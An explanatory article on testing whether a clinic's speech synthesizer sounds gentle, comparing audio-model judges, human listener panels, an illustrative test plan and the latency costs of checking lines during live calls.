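Comparison doesn't help when the judge can barely detect the tone. In tests by Miller and colleagues, the GPT models made more mistakes than the Gemini models when naming the user's emotion. But Gemini 3 Pro still failed the single test 26% of the time on items where it had named the emotion correctly and had chosen the right reply when told the emotion in writing.

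The audit tests whether a judge can choose a reply that suits a user, which is harder than deciding whether a synthesizer followed a request, so the exact percentages may not apply to the clinic's check. Comparing two versions should still cancel out a judge's fixed preference, because a judge that tends to call the clinic's line neutral will do so for both versions and will have to choose the softer one anyway.

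Comparing clips in pairs can also give a judge's biases more influence on the result. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found that speech judges favour louder clips, and do so more consistently in pairs than in single scores. One judge chose clips with a second of silence added to each end only 6.9% of the time, although its single scores for them hardly changed. A soft, unhurried reading could lose for the same reasons. The developer should trim the silence at both ends and ask which speaker sounds calmer, because "Which is better?" lets the judge's other preferences affect the answer more.

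### Better results from some judges

Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported more favourable results in *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*. Four speech models read 20 sentences with detailed style instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and four people scored the 80 recordings from 1 to 5. The average correlation between Gemini's scores and a person's was 0.640, compared with 0.596 between two people. For GPT-4o, the correlation with a person's scores was 0.355.

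Gemini 2.5 Pro may have done better here than on LISTEN because many of the instructions asked for obvious things such as sobbing, stuttering, laughter or a change of volume. Chiang and colleagues also combined five of Gemini's responses for each recording, which removes some random error and gave it an advantage over the individual raters. The study is good evidence that Gemini can detect when a requested laugh is missing, but weaker evidence that it can detect when a voice doesn't sound as kind as requested.

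Training can greatly improve a judge. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SageLM*, trained Qwen2.5-Omni to compare two spoken responses and pick the better one or declare a tie. Its accuracy on the emotion part of their test rose from 39.5% to 95.8%. It learned this from only 4,270 examples about the voice, after about 317,000 about content. An improvement this large fits the idea that audio models hold information about tone that they don't normally use.

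The test was fairly easy, however, because the wrong reading was either neutral or from the opposite group of emotions, such as a sad voice when the instruction was for a happy one. SageLM didn't have to tell a gentle reading from a bored one. The paper's headline figure, 82.79% agreement with people, is the average of four scores for content, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, so it doesn't measure how well SageLM judges a voice. More usefully for developers, SageLM gave consistent verdicts on 96.1% of the voice comparisons when the two recordings were swapped, whereas a judge that tends to favour the first recording would do much worse.

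### How many people need to listen?

Human listeners are the final judges, since the clinic cares about how patients hear the call, but one listener isn't enough. In the audit by Miller and colleagues, five annotators took the single test with the short sentences, and their accuracy ranged from 62% to 100%. Listeners in the E-VOC study also often disagreed about small differences in style.

An odd number of listeners always gives a majority when there are two choices. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026) used 13 listeners, who all rated the same 100 items. If each of 13 listeners has a 65% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 87% of the time. The gain is smaller if the listeners share a bias, for example if they are all young and the clinic's patients are mostly old.

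### Testing the clinic's line

The developer should write down the expected changes before generating any speech. Otherwise they may mistake any change they find for gentleness. If the synthesizer accepts a style prompt, the developer can generate the line about the results 30 times with the gentle prompt and 30 times with "Read this normally", using the same voice. The plain readings show how much the voice varies when the prompt stays the same.

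All the thresholds and results below are invented.

| Feature | Change expected beforehand | Average plain reading | Average gentle reading | Gentle readings in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 to 25% longer | 4.0 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 27 of 30 |
| Loudness | 2 to 6 decibels lower | Reference level | 3 decibels lower | 26 of 30 |
| Arousal, from 0 to 1 | At least 0.05 lower | 0.45 | 0.36 | 25 of 30 |

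The upper limit on the change in loudness keeps the line audible on a poor connection. If 23 readings meet all three conditions, the prompt clearly has an effect, but some of those readings could still sound bored.

The developer should next pair each gentle reading with a plain one and ask an audio judge which speaker sounds calmer and softer. The judge should hear every pair in both orders, and a gentle reading should pass only if the judge picks it both times. A judge that always picks the first recording would pass nothing, and one that guesses at random would pass about a quarter of the readings. The developer should also include some deliberately cheerful readings. If the judge calls these calmer than the plain ones, its other verdicts are not very reliable.

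Finally, 13 people listen to 20 gentle readings drawn at random from the 30, mixed with some plain ones. The sample should include readings that failed the automatic checks, because people may find some of them acceptable. The listeners should know the situation and hear the readings one at a time over a phone line, as a patient would. They answer separate questions about how kind the reading sounds, what news they would expect and whether they would come in.

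A serious reading may sound almost the same as a plain one, so it needs a slightly different test. The developer can set limits on pitch movement and pace, have the judge compare the serious reading with a cheerful version, and ask people whether the serious one sounds like an order.

### From one line to a whole call

Suppose the majority of listeners accept 18 of the 20 gentle readings, a success rate of 90%. If a call has ten lines that need a gentle delivery and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that all ten succeed is

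0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

About two calls in three would contain at least one bad reading. For 90% of calls to have none, each line would have to come out right about 99% of the time.

Twenty readings also give only a rough estimate of the rate. A 95% confidence interval for 18 out of 20 runs from about 70% to 97%, so the share of calls with no bad readings could be from 3% to 74%. Failures may also cluster, for example if one voice reads apologies badly. More calls would then have no bad readings, but the rest would have several.

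### Checking before the patient hears the line

The clinic can check its fixed lines in advance, but when a language model writes a line during the call, the clinic has to check it while the patient waits. A synthesizer can normally start playing a line before it finishes generating it, but a check on the whole line is only possible once all of it has been generated.

In an example with invented timings, a patient might hear the first sound after 0.3 seconds if there is no check. If the system first generates the full line in 1.2 seconds and measures it in 0.05, the wait becomes 1.25 seconds. Adding an audio judge that takes 1.5 seconds raises the wait to 2.75 seconds, and a rejected reading starts the process again. A frightened patient who has just asked "Is it bad?" may take a silence that long to mean yes.

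Retrying a line helps only when the check catches a bad reading. If 90% of readings succeed, a perfect check and one retry would raise the rate to 99%, and about 90% of ten-line calls would have no bad readings. If the check catches only half of the bad readings and never rejects a good one, the success rate rises to 94.5%, and only about 57% of ten-line calls have no bad readings.

The clinic can save time by generating three readings at once and playing the best. Miller and colleagues similarly prepared their test recordings by generating important lines several times, checking them with an emotion classifier and measurements of pitch and rate, and keeping the best acceptable version. A smaller model can also score how well speech matches a written description. *Towards Fine-Grained and Multi-Granular Contrastive Language-Speech Pre-training* (2026) offers one as a cheaper alternative to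 audio judges and reports strong agreement with 20 expert raters, though a developer would need to test it on gentle speech.

During a live call, it probably makes sense to run only the quick measurements before playback, and only on lines where a wrong tone could do harm. If a line fails, the assistant can play an approved recording such as "Let me check that for you" while the synthesizer tries again. If the clinic has permission to keep recordings, the developer can run the slower audio judge on them after the call and send doubtful ones to a person for review.
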